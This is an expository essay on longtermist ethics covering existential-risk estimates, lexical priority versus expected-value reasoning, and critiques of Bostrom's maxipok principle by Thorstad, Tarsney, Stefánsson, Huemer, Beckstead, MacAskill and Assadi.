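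A third hope is that humanity will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everyone. This would help with asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from natural causes at only one in ten thousand this century. An engineered pathogen or a hostile AI system could probably reach a colony on Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be better protected, but establishing them will take many millennia, and a perilous period that lasted until then would be far too long.

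These objections don't show that the risk will stay high. They also leave out the important possibility that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that could manage every other risk. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a note because it raises too many questions to discuss in one paper. Such a change could lower the risk quickly and drastically, as the hypothesis requires. But the entity might also lock in bad values or institutions, which would be another kind of existential catastrophe.

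### Mistakes in published estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad looks for the same kind of problem in other people's calculations. The journal *Ethics* published this working paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

One mistake is to consider the cumulative risk over a whole era instead of the risk in each period. Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction of 10⁻⁸ is in the probability of losing a future of ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long at a constant risk, the risk can be at most about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad gives 1.6.) This is about a hundred thousand times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists estimate for this century, and we have little control over what people do a million centuries from now. If our generation ran a one-in-ten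 risk, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

The criticism is strong if the risk is constant. But suppose that humanity, if it survived this century, would have a 10% chance of lasting the full ten million centuries. Reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁷ would then reduce the cumulative risk by 10⁻⁸ without any further action. So whether Bostrom's reduction is tiny or enormous depends on whether we are living in a time of perils.

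People also make the mistake of ignoring background risk, by which Thorstad means all the dangers that a project leaves unchanged. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its present level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. With one of their three methods for estimating the biological risk, saving a year of life costs $18 to $50. But if the total risk from all sources is 20% per century, people who escape a pandemic will probably be killed by something else before long, and Thorstad finds that the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000. He compares these figures with about $100 per year of life for the best global health programmes.

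This estimate depends heavily on the total risk that we assume. At 1% per century, allowing for background risk leaves it at $18 to $50, and counting only this century's reduction raises it to between $1,800 and $5,000. It also depends on the method for estimating biological risk. With the highest of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures for that risk, both corrections together bring the cost to $250 even when the total risk is 20%, which is slightly worse than the best global health programmes.

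Background risk also came up when David Mathers asked, in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025), whether leading longtermists had answered these objections. One commenter defended donations to asteroid monitoring, arguing that they do more than twice as much good in the long term as the best charities do in the short term. Another replied that if AI poses a large risk within decades, as many longtermists believe, detecting asteroids may protect only those decades.

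Finally, Thorstad argues that the estimates ignore population dynamics by treating the number of people a region could support as the number who will live there. MacAskill imagines ten billion people living on Earth for another 500 million years, which gives 5 × 10¹⁶ future lives. But birth rates in most developed countries have been below replacement for decades, and many demographers expect the world's population to begin shrinking by about the end of this century. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Even without any risk of extinction, that is about one two-millionth of MacAskill's figure.

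This would even undermine Parfit's comparison of the two wars. If each generation is smaller than the last by a fixed proportion, the number of future births is proportional to the number of people alive now. Suppose 30 billion births lie ahead. A war that kills 99% of people then prevents about 29.7 billion of them, and killing the survivors as well prevents only 0.3 billion more. Even counting every future life, the step from peace to near-extinction is again 99 times as large as the step from near-extinction to extinction. But the survivors might have much larger families than people in rich countries do today.

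Projections like these are uncertain over thousands of years. Groups with high birth rates might come to make up most of the population, or technology might make raising children much easier. Thorstad points out that birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups where they are highest, and that they have kept falling through two centuries of labour-saving inventions. But he accepts that a digital population designed to value expansion might come much closer to filling the available space. The demographic evidence therefore counts strongly against the estimate of 10¹⁶ lives, which assumes that people stay on Earth, but much less against the estimate of 10⁵².

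### Uncertainty about the risk

Mathers observes that Thorstad probably hasn't looked as hard for mistakes that make the estimates too *low*. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a stronger reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), arguing that Thorstad's corrections remove only a few orders of magnitude, which isn't enough when the future might be so large. He also argues that we should give some credence to humanity reaching a state in which extinction risk is close to zero. Even if this is unlikely, it can account for most of the expected value.

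In Thorstad's own model, even a small chance that risk will fall sharply makes reducing it now far more valuable. Suppose you are 99% sure that the risk will be 20% in every century forever, but give a 1% chance to a future with two perilous centuries followed by a risk of one in a million per century. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1*v* in the first case and about 16,000*v* in the second. Its overall expected value is then about 160*v*, or 1,600 times what it would be if you were certain of the constant risk. The argument therefore works as long as you can't rule out that we live in a time of perils.

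This seems to be the best reply to Thorstad, and others have made similar points. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum critique of his work, complains that academic critics of longtermism don't take enough account of uncertainty about which model is right. But on this reply, the value of reducing existential risk comes mostly from a scenario that we ourselves consider improbable, and it depends on how improbable we think it is, which is very hard to judge. If we put the chance of eventual safety at one in a million instead of 1%, the overall value of the cut in risk would fall from about 160*v* to less than 0.12*v*.

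### How long our influence lasts

The commenter contrasts Thorstad with Tarsney, who includes this kind of uncertainty in his assessment of longtermism. Tarsney asks whether the importance of the far future grows faster than our ability to predict our effects on it shrinks. Lasting effects that matter are much harder to find than ones that don't. For example, if you bury an object that doesn't corrode, you can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years, but this doesn't matter to anyone.

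He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health work in poor countries would gain 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, each equivalent to a year in good health. Work on existential safety would raise humanity's probability of surviving the next thousand years by *p*. To estimate *p*, he calculates that $1 million pays for about 20,000 hours of work, which is two trillionths of all the work people will do in that time. If all this work together could change the probability of survival by one percentage point, the share that $1 million buys would change it by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

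The benefit may not last. After the thousand years are over, there is a constant chance *r* each year of what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event, which makes the earlier success irrelevant. Humanity might go extinct after all, for example. While it survives, it gains *v*ₑ a year on Earth, which Tarsney sets at 6 billion QALYs, and *v*ₛ from every star it settles, which he sets at 5% of that. The settlers spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. If *n*(*t*) is the number of stars they have reached after *t* years, the expected value of the safety work is

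*p* × ∫ (*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ*n*(*t*)) e^(−*rt*) d*t*,

where the integral runs until the universe can no longer support life. The factor e^(−*rt*) is the probability that no nullifying event has happened by time *t*.

With these figures, existential safety beats public health if *r* is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% per century. A risk of 20% per century, or about 0.22% a year, is more than 16 times that threshold, and the safety work would then gain less than one QALY. But *r* applies only after the next thousand years, so someone can think the risk is very high today and still expect it to be below the threshold by then.

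The speed of settlement also matters. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the distance, so as long as settlement accounts for most of the value, the expected value is roughly proportional to the cube of the speed divided by the fourth power of *r*. Thorstad thinks that each colony would need about a thousand years to grow before its people had reason to move on, and the next star is typically about five light years away. On these figures, expansion would be twenty times slower and its value about 8,000 times lower, and the threshold for *r* would fall to 0.0000145 a year, or about 0.145% per century. If humanity never leaves the Earth, the integral reduces to *pv*ₑ/*r*, and with the same figures *r* has to be below about one in a million per century.

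Tarsney concludes that the expected-value case for longtermism looks robust if we are willing to rely on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, because some chance of a very low *r* or a very large civilization is enough to support it. But he also concludes that, on some plausible views about the world, most of the expected value comes from these improbable cases. Suppose you are 99.9% confident that *r* is 0.001 a year, so that spending $1 million on safety gains only a few QALYs. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, *r* is 0.00001 and the same money gains more than 300 million. The expected gain is then over 300,000 QALYs, at least thirty times as much as from public health, even though you are 99.9% confident that *r* has a value at which public health would do more good in expectation.

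## How close the priority comes to being lexical

In Tarsney's comparison, public health sometimes beats existential safety, because a tiny probability multiplied by a finite value can give a small product. If existential safety had lexical priority, public health could win only if it reduced the risk by at least as much. There are three rules that someone might have in mind when they say that existential safety comes first:

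- *The lexical rule.* Choose the action that gives the highest probability of an OK outcome. If two actions tie exactly, choose the one that does more good in other ways.
- *Literal maxipok.* Choose the action that gives the highest probability of an OK outcome. If two actions tie, choose either.
- *The expected-value rule.* Choose the action with the highest expected value, counting existential catastrophe as an enormous but finite loss.

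In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (2024), the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson examines a precise version of the lexical rule, which other philosophers have proposed as a model of precaution in environmental and health policy. The rule gives every outcome two scores. The first is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, so its expected value is minus the probability of catastrophe. The second covers ordinary costs and benefits, and it counts only when the options being compared have the same expected first score.

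Suppose programmes A and B reduce existential risk by exactly the same amount, but B also eradicates malaria. The lexical rule and the expected-value rule both favour B, while literal maxipok ranks them equally. Now suppose A reduces the risk by one part in 10¹⁰⁰ more than B. The lexical rule and literal maxipok both favour A, but the expected-value rule still favours B on every estimate we have seen of the future's value.

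### The break-even reduction

To find out how small a reduction in risk can be and still justify a given cost, let a catastrophe be worth 0 and the future without one be worth *V*. An action raises the probability of avoiding catastrophe from *q* to *q* + Δ, at a certain cost *c* in the same units. The change in expected value is

(*q* + Δ)*V* − *c* − *qV* = Δ*V* − *c*,

which is positive exactly when Δ > *c*/*V*. The break-even reduction is therefore *c*/*V*. The table gives it for two costs, measured in lives.

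| Value of the future (*V*) | Cost of a million lives | Cost of a billion lives |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion present lives | 1.25 in 10,000 | 1 in 8 |
| 10¹⁶ lives | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁵² lives | 10⁻⁴⁶ | 10⁻⁴³ |

Under the lexical rule, any cut in risk justifies any sacrifice that doesn't itself make a catastrophe more likely. The expected-value rule justifies a sacrifice only if the cut in risk exceeds a break-even size, however large *V* is.

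Whether this difference matters in practice depends on how much good a given sum can do. GiveWell estimated that vitamin A supplements save a life for roughly $3,000, so saving a million lives costs about $3 billion. Todd's estimate, scaled down to that sum, implies that spending it on existential safety would lower the risk by 3 in 10,000, which is above the break-even reduction even if only present lives count. Tarsney's cautious estimate, scaled up to the same sum, implies a reduction of only 6 × 10⁻¹¹. That is worth 600,000 lives if 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, so the supplements do more good, but if 10⁵² lives are at stake, the safety work is better by a factor of more than 10³⁵.

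So even a future of 10¹⁶ lives doesn't guarantee near-lexical priority. If our influence on the risk is as small as Tarsney estimates, existential safety and vitamin A are close in cost-effectiveness. The value at stake may also be much lower than 10¹⁶ lives. At a constant risk of 20% per century, Thorstad's correction reduces *V* in Bostrom's scenario to five billion lives, and the risk must then be cut by 2 in 10,000 to outweigh the loss of a million lives.

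### When other goods would count

The lexical rule lets other goods decide only exact ties, and these almost never happen. Suppose a city can build either a hospital or a concert hall. The hospital will keep some people alive who go on to study viruses, run for office or have children who do. The concert hall may change who visits the city and when they go home. These effects on existential risk are minute, but a reasonable observer, given all the evidence, would be very unlikely to judge them exactly equal. Even if the probabilities of existential catastrophe differ only in the fortieth decimal place, the rule requires the city to choose the building with the lower probability, however many patients the hospital would treat.

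Under the lexical rule, other goods affect a choice only when the options carry equal existential risk. Such ties are very rare, so in practice other goods would count for nothing, though someone who accepts the rule might say they still count, only less. Literal maxipok is slightly worse, since it ignores other goods even in a tie.

Under the expected-value rule, reducing existential risk can also outweigh ordinary benefits. Bostrom writes that one might argue that even the "tiniest" reduction in existential risk has a greater expected value than saving a billion lives for certain. Taken strictly, this can't be true if the value of the future is finite. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, for example, a reduction of 10⁻⁸ is worth only a hundred million lives. He also suggests that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk, "positive or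 negative", than through its direct benefit. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, this is true if saving them changes the risk by more than one in ten million. A billion people are about an eighth of the world's population, so a change of that size is plausible. It is much harder to say whether the risk would rise or fall, because more people could mean more vaccine researchers but also more people who could build a biological weapon.

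If we can't tell whether the indirect effect is good or bad, it isn't obvious why we should save the billion people. Suppose that saving them will change the risk by 10⁻⁵ in one direction or the other. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the indirect effect is worth 100 billion lives, a hundred times the direct benefit. But its *expected* value depends on how likely each direction is:

- If both directions are equally likely, the indirect effects cancel, and saving the billion people is worth a billion lives.
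- If there is a 50.5% chance that the risk falls and a 49.5% chance that it rises, the expected indirect effect is a gain of another billion lives.
- If those chances are reversed, the expected indirect effect is a loss of a billion lives, which cancels the whole direct benefit.

If we thought it any more likely that saving a billion people would increase existential risk, the expected-value rule would favour letting them die. The lexical rule would favour this if we thought an increase even slightly more likely than a decrease. If the two were equally likely, literal maxipok would be indifferent between saving them and letting them die.

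Hardly anyone has evidence good enough to justify leaning half a percentage point either way on such a question. We could treat the two directions as equally likely, in which case ordinary beneficence keeps its full value. But exact equality is suspicious for the same reason as an exact tie between the hospital and the concert hall. We could also refuse to assign any probability to the direction of the effect. The expected-value rule then doesn't rank the options, and we need some other reason to save people. Most of us think we have one, namely that they are in danger and we can help them. Bostrom allows for such reasons when he says there are other moral ends, but his argument from the size of the future doesn't provide them.

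### Continuity

Economists and philosophers often defend expected-value reasoning by deriving it from conditions on rational preference. One of these is continuity, which lexical rankings violate. If outcome A is better than B, and B is better than C, continuity requires some probability *p*, strictly between 0 and 1, at which B for certain is as good as a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise. This means that no outcome is so bad that we should refuse every gamble that risks it for something better.

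This can sound wrong when C is terrible and A is only slightly better than B. Many people think they would never risk their lives for $10, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out, they would probably go back across a road for a dropped $10 bill, despite a tiny chance of being killed by a car.

In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson compares a fantastic future, the same future with one person living one more happy minute, and an existential catastrophe. If the fantastic future contains 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each, the expected-value rule favours risking catastrophe for the extra minute when the chance of catastrophe is below about 2 in 10²⁴, whereas the lexical rule forbids the gamble however small that chance is.

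Stefánsson says that maxipok violates continuity too, because it also forbids the gamble. This is right if the extra minute makes the future better. But literal maxipok treats all OK outcomes as equally good. Someone who cared only about whether the outcome was OK could assign 1 to every OK outcome and 0 to every catastrophe, and then maximize expected utility. They wouldn't violate continuity, because they wouldn't think that A was better than B. Their mistake, if it is one, would be to place no value on the extra minute, or on a billion extra years of happiness.

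It may still be rational to violate continuity. We do cross streets, but this doesn't show that we would be irrational if we refused, and perhaps the car never crosses our minds. Stefánsson therefore looks for a more basic reason to accept small risks of catastrophe. He considers a planner who wants to maximize some continuous quantity, such as social welfare, and ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best in small steps. The argument runs as follows:

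1. The planner would give up the second-best outcome for a good enough gamble between the best and the third-best. These outcomes are all close together, so this is easy to accept.
2. If we replace the third-best outcome in the gamble with the fourth-best, which is only slightly worse, we can compensate the planner by making the bad result less likely.
3. We can repeat this, one small step at a time, until the bad result is a catastrophe.

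The planner should therefore accept some small chance of catastrophe for a tiny improvement. To avoid this conclusion, they would have to say that at some point in the series a slightly worse outcome is so much more serious that no reduction in its probability, short of eliminating it, can compensate.

Extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction, as Stefánsson allows in the 2024 paper. But existential catastrophe also includes futures in which humanity survives but loses too much of its potential, and these lie on a continuous scale. If the threshold for catastrophe is 10% of the attainable value, a lexical rule would put the small improvement from a future worth 9% of that value to one worth 11% ahead of any benefit that leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged.

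Making the threshold vague doesn't help. Stefánsson shows this with patients in intensive care, but the same problem arises for the value of the future. Suppose that a loss of 0.01 never turns an OK future into a catastrophe. We could then justify a long series of such losses, each in return for some other benefit, until we reached a future that was clearly a catastrophe. By the lexical rule, the future we started with is better than this one, whatever benefits we gained along the way. We would prefer each future to the one before it, but the first to the last, so our preferences would be cyclic. We could avoid the cycle by forbidding both options whenever it is unclear which is better, but then we might have no permissible option at all.

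### Huemer's problem of risk

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) that almost any lexical theory has trouble with uncertainty. If a reason outweighs any amount of some lesser good when we are certain it applies, we also need to know how to weigh it when it only *might* apply. Huemer considers three answers.

One is that the higher reason takes priority at any probability above zero. His example is the view that a great work of art is worth more than any improvement to lives that are barely worth living. Almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece if we pay for their training, so on this view all charitable money should go to art before any goes to poverty relief. Stefánsson's example is about human extinction. Before CERN started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics feared it would create a black hole and end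 humanity. He thinks CERN was right to go ahead but couldn't have been absolutely certain that the critics were wrong. Under the lexical rule, even a tiny increase in the probability of extinction would have been enough reason to abandon the experiment, however useful the results (unless they lowered the risk of catastrophe in some other way).

A second answer is that the higher reason takes priority only when we are certain that it applies. We are never certain that an action will prevent an existential catastrophe, so existential safety would never have priority.

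The remaining answer is to set a threshold. Suppose that a cut in existential risk of at least one in a million outranks every other good, while a large enough famine relief programme can outweigh a smaller cut. Two safety projects would each cut the risk by 0.6 in a million and use half of a fund's budget. If the fund's managers consider the projects separately, they should reject both and pay for famine relief. If they consider them together, they should fund both, because the total cut is 1.2 in a million. It seems absurd that the right decision should depend on how the managers group the projects. The same problem may arise for anyone who thinks that cutting the risk by a percentage point is worth more than any amount of ordinary benefits, but that cutting it by a billionth of a point is not.

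Anyone who replies that we should always judge the whole series of actions has to decide whose actions belong to it, as Huemer argues in a discussion of juries and the risk of convicting innocent people. If the series includes everyone's safety projects, whether a donation takes absolute priority could depend on what a stranger gave yesterday. If it includes only the donor's own projects, two people with the same money and evidence could have different duties because of what they gave in the past.

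Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) argues, in reply to this kind of criticism, that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance under risk. As Stefánsson describes his view, we may ignore a possibility if it is improbable enough compared with the likeliest alternative. CERN could then have run its experiment. But Stefánsson objects that a precise cut-off still gives enormous importance to a trivial difference. If one more professor joined the critics and pushed the probability just over the cut-off, no benefit could justify the experiment.

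Huemer's own solution is to give up lexical priority. A reason that has finite weight *W* when we are certain it applies has weight *pW* when the probability that it applies is *p*. Such a reason can still be very important, but a large enough amount of another good can outweigh it. For existential safety, this is the expected-value rule, with *V* as the weight and the reduction in risk as the probability.

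### Which rule the argument supports

Bostrom's argument also leads to the expected-value rule, because he multiplies a finite number of lives by a probability, which gives a finite weight. In a note he sets aside the problems raised by infinite values and extremely small chances. Infinite value wouldn't justify the lexical rule, at least on the simplest way of calculating. If the future were infinitely valuable, any reduction in risk would have infinite expected value. A cut of ten percentage points would then be no better than a cut of one in a trillion, whereas the lexical rule always favours the larger cut.

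The argument can support the lexical rule or literal maxipok only as an approximation. If two actions don't differ in how good they make the surviving futures, all three rules agree whenever the difference in risk is above the break-even reduction. This can make the simpler rules useful. Stefánsson reports a defence along these lines by Bartha and DesRoches, who point out that we often can't specify probabilities and values precisely enough to calculate expected utility. Someone who knows which of two policies is safer, but not by how much, can still follow maxipok.

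But they still need reason to think the difference in risk is large enough. If the future contains 10⁵² lives and we give tiny probabilities their full weight, almost any difference we could detect would be large enough, and the priority of existential safety would be near-lexical. If it contains 10¹⁶ lives, the comparison with vitamin A shows that we can't take this for granted. Bostrom likewise makes his advice conditional, saying we would do well to focus on existential safety *if* it achieves many orders of magnitude more expected good than the alternatives.

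## Whether all surviving futures are about equally good

So far we have mostly compared existential safety with helping people alive now, for example through vitamin A supplements. But some actions might make the whole future slightly better without making catastrophe any less likely. Suppose 10¹⁶ people will live, and an action now improves each of their lives by one part in a million. The gain is equivalent to ten billion lives, whereas Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ in existential risk is worth a hundred million. The size of the future multiplies both benefits, so it is no reason to prefer one to the other.

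### Beckstead's objection and Bostrom's reply

This objection goes back to *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013) by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He agreed with Bostrom that our effects on the far future matter most, but thought that these effects include much more than a change in existential risk. If Thomas Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else would have done it later, so he mainly sped up progress. But the framers of the US Constitution could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote has been hard to change ever since. Beckstead calls a lasting effect like theirs a trajectory change. He counts preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme example, but a later forum post, *past and future trajectory changes*, limits the term to improvements that come about in some other way. This narrower sense is more useful for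 comparing trajectory changes with reducing existential risk.

Beckstead grants that it would be better to prevent extinction than to improve our social norms so that the future goes one millionth better. But a donor has to compare opportunities rather than results, and the smaller problem may be the better one to work on if it is much easier to solve or if hardly anyone is working on it. Bostrom had argued that existential safety matters more than helping people now or speeding up progress. Beckstead objects that Bostrom had not shown that it matters more than other trajectory changes.

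Bostrom replied by email, and Beckstead published the reply with his post. Bostrom wrote that we can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it becomes "maximize expected good", which contains no information about the world. He also pointed out that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes. In the same reply, he said that the concept is most useful if futures are either very good or very bad. He gave two reasons why they might be: extinction is more or less all or nothing, and many civilizations that are good enough might approach the best possible course over time.

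But he conceded that global values and coordination may vary by degrees in some scenarios, and that the value of the long-term outcome may vary with them. Beckstead therefore argued that the size of the future doesn't show that reducing existential risk comes first unless we can be highly confident that surviving civilizations will converge on something close to the best possible outcome.

### Strong World Government

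In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi go further and describe a case in which following maxipok does harm. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilization 5% less valuable at all future times. Maxipok favours the world government, because a future that is 5% less valuable is still OK. But if extinction is worth 0 and survival without the world government is worth 1, forming it lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95.

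MacAskill and Assadi divide the impact of an action into two parts. They compare it with a baseline in which we simply waste the time or money we have. Let *P*₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe in the baseline and *K*₀ the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, and let *P*₁ and *K*₁ be the same quantities given the action. If we count catastrophe as 0, the action changes expected value by *P*₁*K*₁ − *P*₀*K*₀, which we can rewrite as

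(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first term is the action's *existential impact*, the value it adds by changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its *trajectory impact*, the value it adds by changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. In Strong World Government, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, for a total of −0.04.

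The table compares this with a variant in which the world government also prevents bioterrorism but has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth nothing, and otherwise does no harm.

| | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if avoided | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every future 5% worse | 100% | 0.95 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
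| 5% chance of a worthless tyranny | 95% | 1 | −0.04 | 0 | −0.04 |

Expected value falls by the same amount in both cases. But a worthless tyranny is an existential catastrophe, so in the variant maxipok implies opposing the world government. Maxipok gives the wrong answer only when the harm makes each surviving future slightly worse.

The original case assumes that the world government prevents extinction for only one century, while its costs last forever. Suppose instead that bioterrorism would pose a 1% risk of extinction in each of the next ten centuries, and that the world government would remove all of it. The chance of surviving those centuries would rise from about 90.4% to 100%, which is worth more than the 5% loss. The case also requires the costs to be fairly certain. If there were less than a 20% chance of a permanent 5% loss, and otherwise no loss, the original gain of 0.01 would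 be larger than the expected loss. So the case isn't much of an argument against real proposals for world government, but it shows that maximizing the probability of an OK outcome can make the expected future worse.

### Dichotomy

An occasional counterexample doesn't refute a rule of thumb, so MacAskill and Assadi direct their main argument at their more precise version of maxipok. Under this version, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best on overall impact is also close to near-best on existential impact. For example, "near-best" could mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" could mean 88%.

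Suppose a foundation is choosing between two projects (the numbers are invented). The first has an existential impact of 0.010 and no trajectory impact. The second has an existential impact of 0.002 and a trajectory impact of 0.010. The second is the best overall, with a total impact of 0.012, but it has only 20% of the greatest existential impact available. If the most important decisions are like this, the precise version of maxipok is false.

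The best defence of it, in their view, is a claim about the future that they call Dichotomy. Consider the difference that intelligent life originating with humans might make to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters, one close to zero and the other at some high value, and nothing we do can move outcomes into the space between or beyond them. MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions:

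1. We can meaningfully change the probability that the future falls into the low cluster.
2. Moving an outcome within a cluster makes very little difference compared with moving it from one cluster to the other.

Trajectory impact must then be very small compared with existential impact. Almost all of a near-best action's value must come from making catastrophe less likely, so the action must also be close to near-best on existential impact.

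They call these assumptions fairly innocuous and don't challenge them. But Dichotomy supports maxipok only if the differences we can make within a cluster are small compared with the gap between clusters *multiplied by* the change in probability we can achieve. Suppose the high cluster runs from 0.99 to 1, so the gap is about a hundred times as wide as the cluster. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point then gains only about 0.01, the same as moving every surviving future from the bottom of the high cluster to the top. If the best available safety project lowers the risk by one in a million, trajectory changes could matter more even within a cluster ten thousand times narrower than the gap.

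It may seem obvious that value could fall anywhere between the clusters, since a dictator who controlled the whole world forever could make it wonderful, terrible or anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi still think three defences of Dichotomy deserve a proper answer.

### Convergence on a near-best society

The first defence is Bostrom's suggestion that good enough civilizations approach the best possible course. As MacAskill and Assadi interpret it, any civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. People might converge because they eventually work out what is morally right and act on it, or because cultural evolution pushes every society towards the same form.

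An immortal dictator is a problem for both explanations, because no rival society puts them under evolutionary pressure and they may not care what is right. If they suspected that a moral argument would change their goals, they could also make sure they never heard it. Less extreme futures can go wrong in similar ways, since ordinary people might never discover what is good, put their own interests first, or be unable to undo the decisions of earlier generations.

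Another argument for convergence is economic. Suppose people get less and less from each further unit they spend on themselves, but about the same from each unit they spend on moral ends. Economists call such preferences quasilinear and write them as *U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *x* is spending on oneself and *y* is spending on moral ends. If someone's utility is 1,000 ln *x* + *y*, for instance, they spend their first 1,000 units on themselves and the rest on moral ends. With 2,000 units, they spend half on moral ends, and with a billion, they spend 99.9999%. In a rich enough future, even people who care only slightly about morality might therefore devote nearly all their resources to it.

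MacAskill and Assadi have two replies. First, some selfish desires don't fade with wealth. People might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. If many people want to be richer than everyone else, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. Second, people may pursue mistaken moral ends. For example, those with resources to spare could build endless temples to their god.

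A commenter on *Against Maxipok* defends a limited form of convergence. People who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, have reason to pool their evidence, and their views may then become more alike. This doesn't work for people attached to a particular cause, since someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows can agree on every fact and still want different things. The defence therefore requires that most people with power in the future care about doing what is right rather than about a particular cause, and that they converge on something close to the truth. If they agreed on a mistake, their future might not be in the high cluster.

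### An upper bound on value

Even if societies don't converge, many different ones might be about equally good because value has a ceiling. *Bounded total utilitarianism* is a view of this kind. It adds up everyone's well-being and then applies a function *f* that always rises but never passes some limit:

*V* = *f*(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is one such function. If we measure total well-being in suitable units, a total of 1 has a value of 0.76, a total of 2 has a value of 0.96, and no total has a value above 1. A future with a total of 20 is only about 4% better than one with a total of 2. If most surviving futures have a total of at least 2, then most of them are nearly as good as possible.

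MacAskill and Assadi give an intuitive reason to accept a ceiling. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people alive at any time, with little suffering, great freedom and a restored natural world. They wouldn't give it up for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of a better future, however good that future was. But if we rank gambles by expected value, refusing this one implies only that the best future is at most a thousand times as good as the utopia, whereas Dichotomy requires the utopia to be close to the ceiling.

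The ceiling must also be low enough for most surviving futures to come close to it, but well above where the world is now. If the world is already near the ceiling, we have little to gain from a long future, and the argument for putting existential safety first becomes much weaker.

A bounded view also makes the value of what we do depend on people we can't affect. Adding 0.1 units of well-being to an otherwise empty universe increases value by about 0.1. If happy aliens already contribute 3 units, the same addition increases value by 0.0009. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that ancient societies or distant aliens should matter to what we ought to do today. If there are enough aliens, the ceiling also no longer supports Dichotomy, because a curve is almost straight over a small range. With 3 units already in the universe, a human future that adds 0.002 is worth 1.998 times as much as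 one that adds 0.001, which is almost the same ratio as there would be without a ceiling.

Suffering poses a further problem. Suppose all the resources of the solar system will support a huge population in excruciating pain, and the only way to prevent this is to build a machine that might end civilization painlessly but might instead make the population ten times larger. If there is also a floor on value, the larger hell may be hardly any worse than the smaller one, and the machine could be worth building even if it would very probably fail. MacAskill and Assadi think it at least fairly plausible that the larger hell is ten times as bad. It would then make sense to build the machine only if the chance of a painless end were above 90%. (They write that this chance must be below 10%, which seems to swap the two outcomes.)

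If goodness has a ceiling but badness has no floor, bad futures can range from slightly bad to terrible, so they don't form a cluster. The best thing we could do might be to make a terrible future less terrible. Humanity's survival could also plausibly be bad in expectation. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so if a utopia the size of our solar system is near the ceiling, a future that used every star system to produce suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. If such a future had a probability of more than one in 10²², it would outweigh everything good about survival, and promoting extinction might be among the best things we could do.

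Someone who adopted a ceiling to avoid fanaticism probably wouldn't be persuaded by such a small probability. They could also restore the floor, but then they would have to say that multiplying a sufficiently large hell by ten hardly makes it worse. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* also doubts that a future civilization would contain vast numbers of miserable lives, because people whose lives weren't worth living could end them. But this wouldn't help animals, or digital beings whose owners could stop them from switching themselves off.

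### Whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest

According to the third defence, good futures are rare and far better than all others. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever use of matter and energy produces the most value per unit of resources. If hedonists are right that only pleasant experience is good, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per joule. If valorium is thousands of times better than almost anything else people are likely to do with the same resources, a future without it is worth almost nothing compared with one in which civilization produces it.

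To make this precise, they consider how efficiently future people are likely to turn resources into value. Their claim, which they call Extremity of the Best, is that the average efficiency of uses that do some good but fall clearly short of the best is less than a thousandth of the average efficiency of the very best uses.

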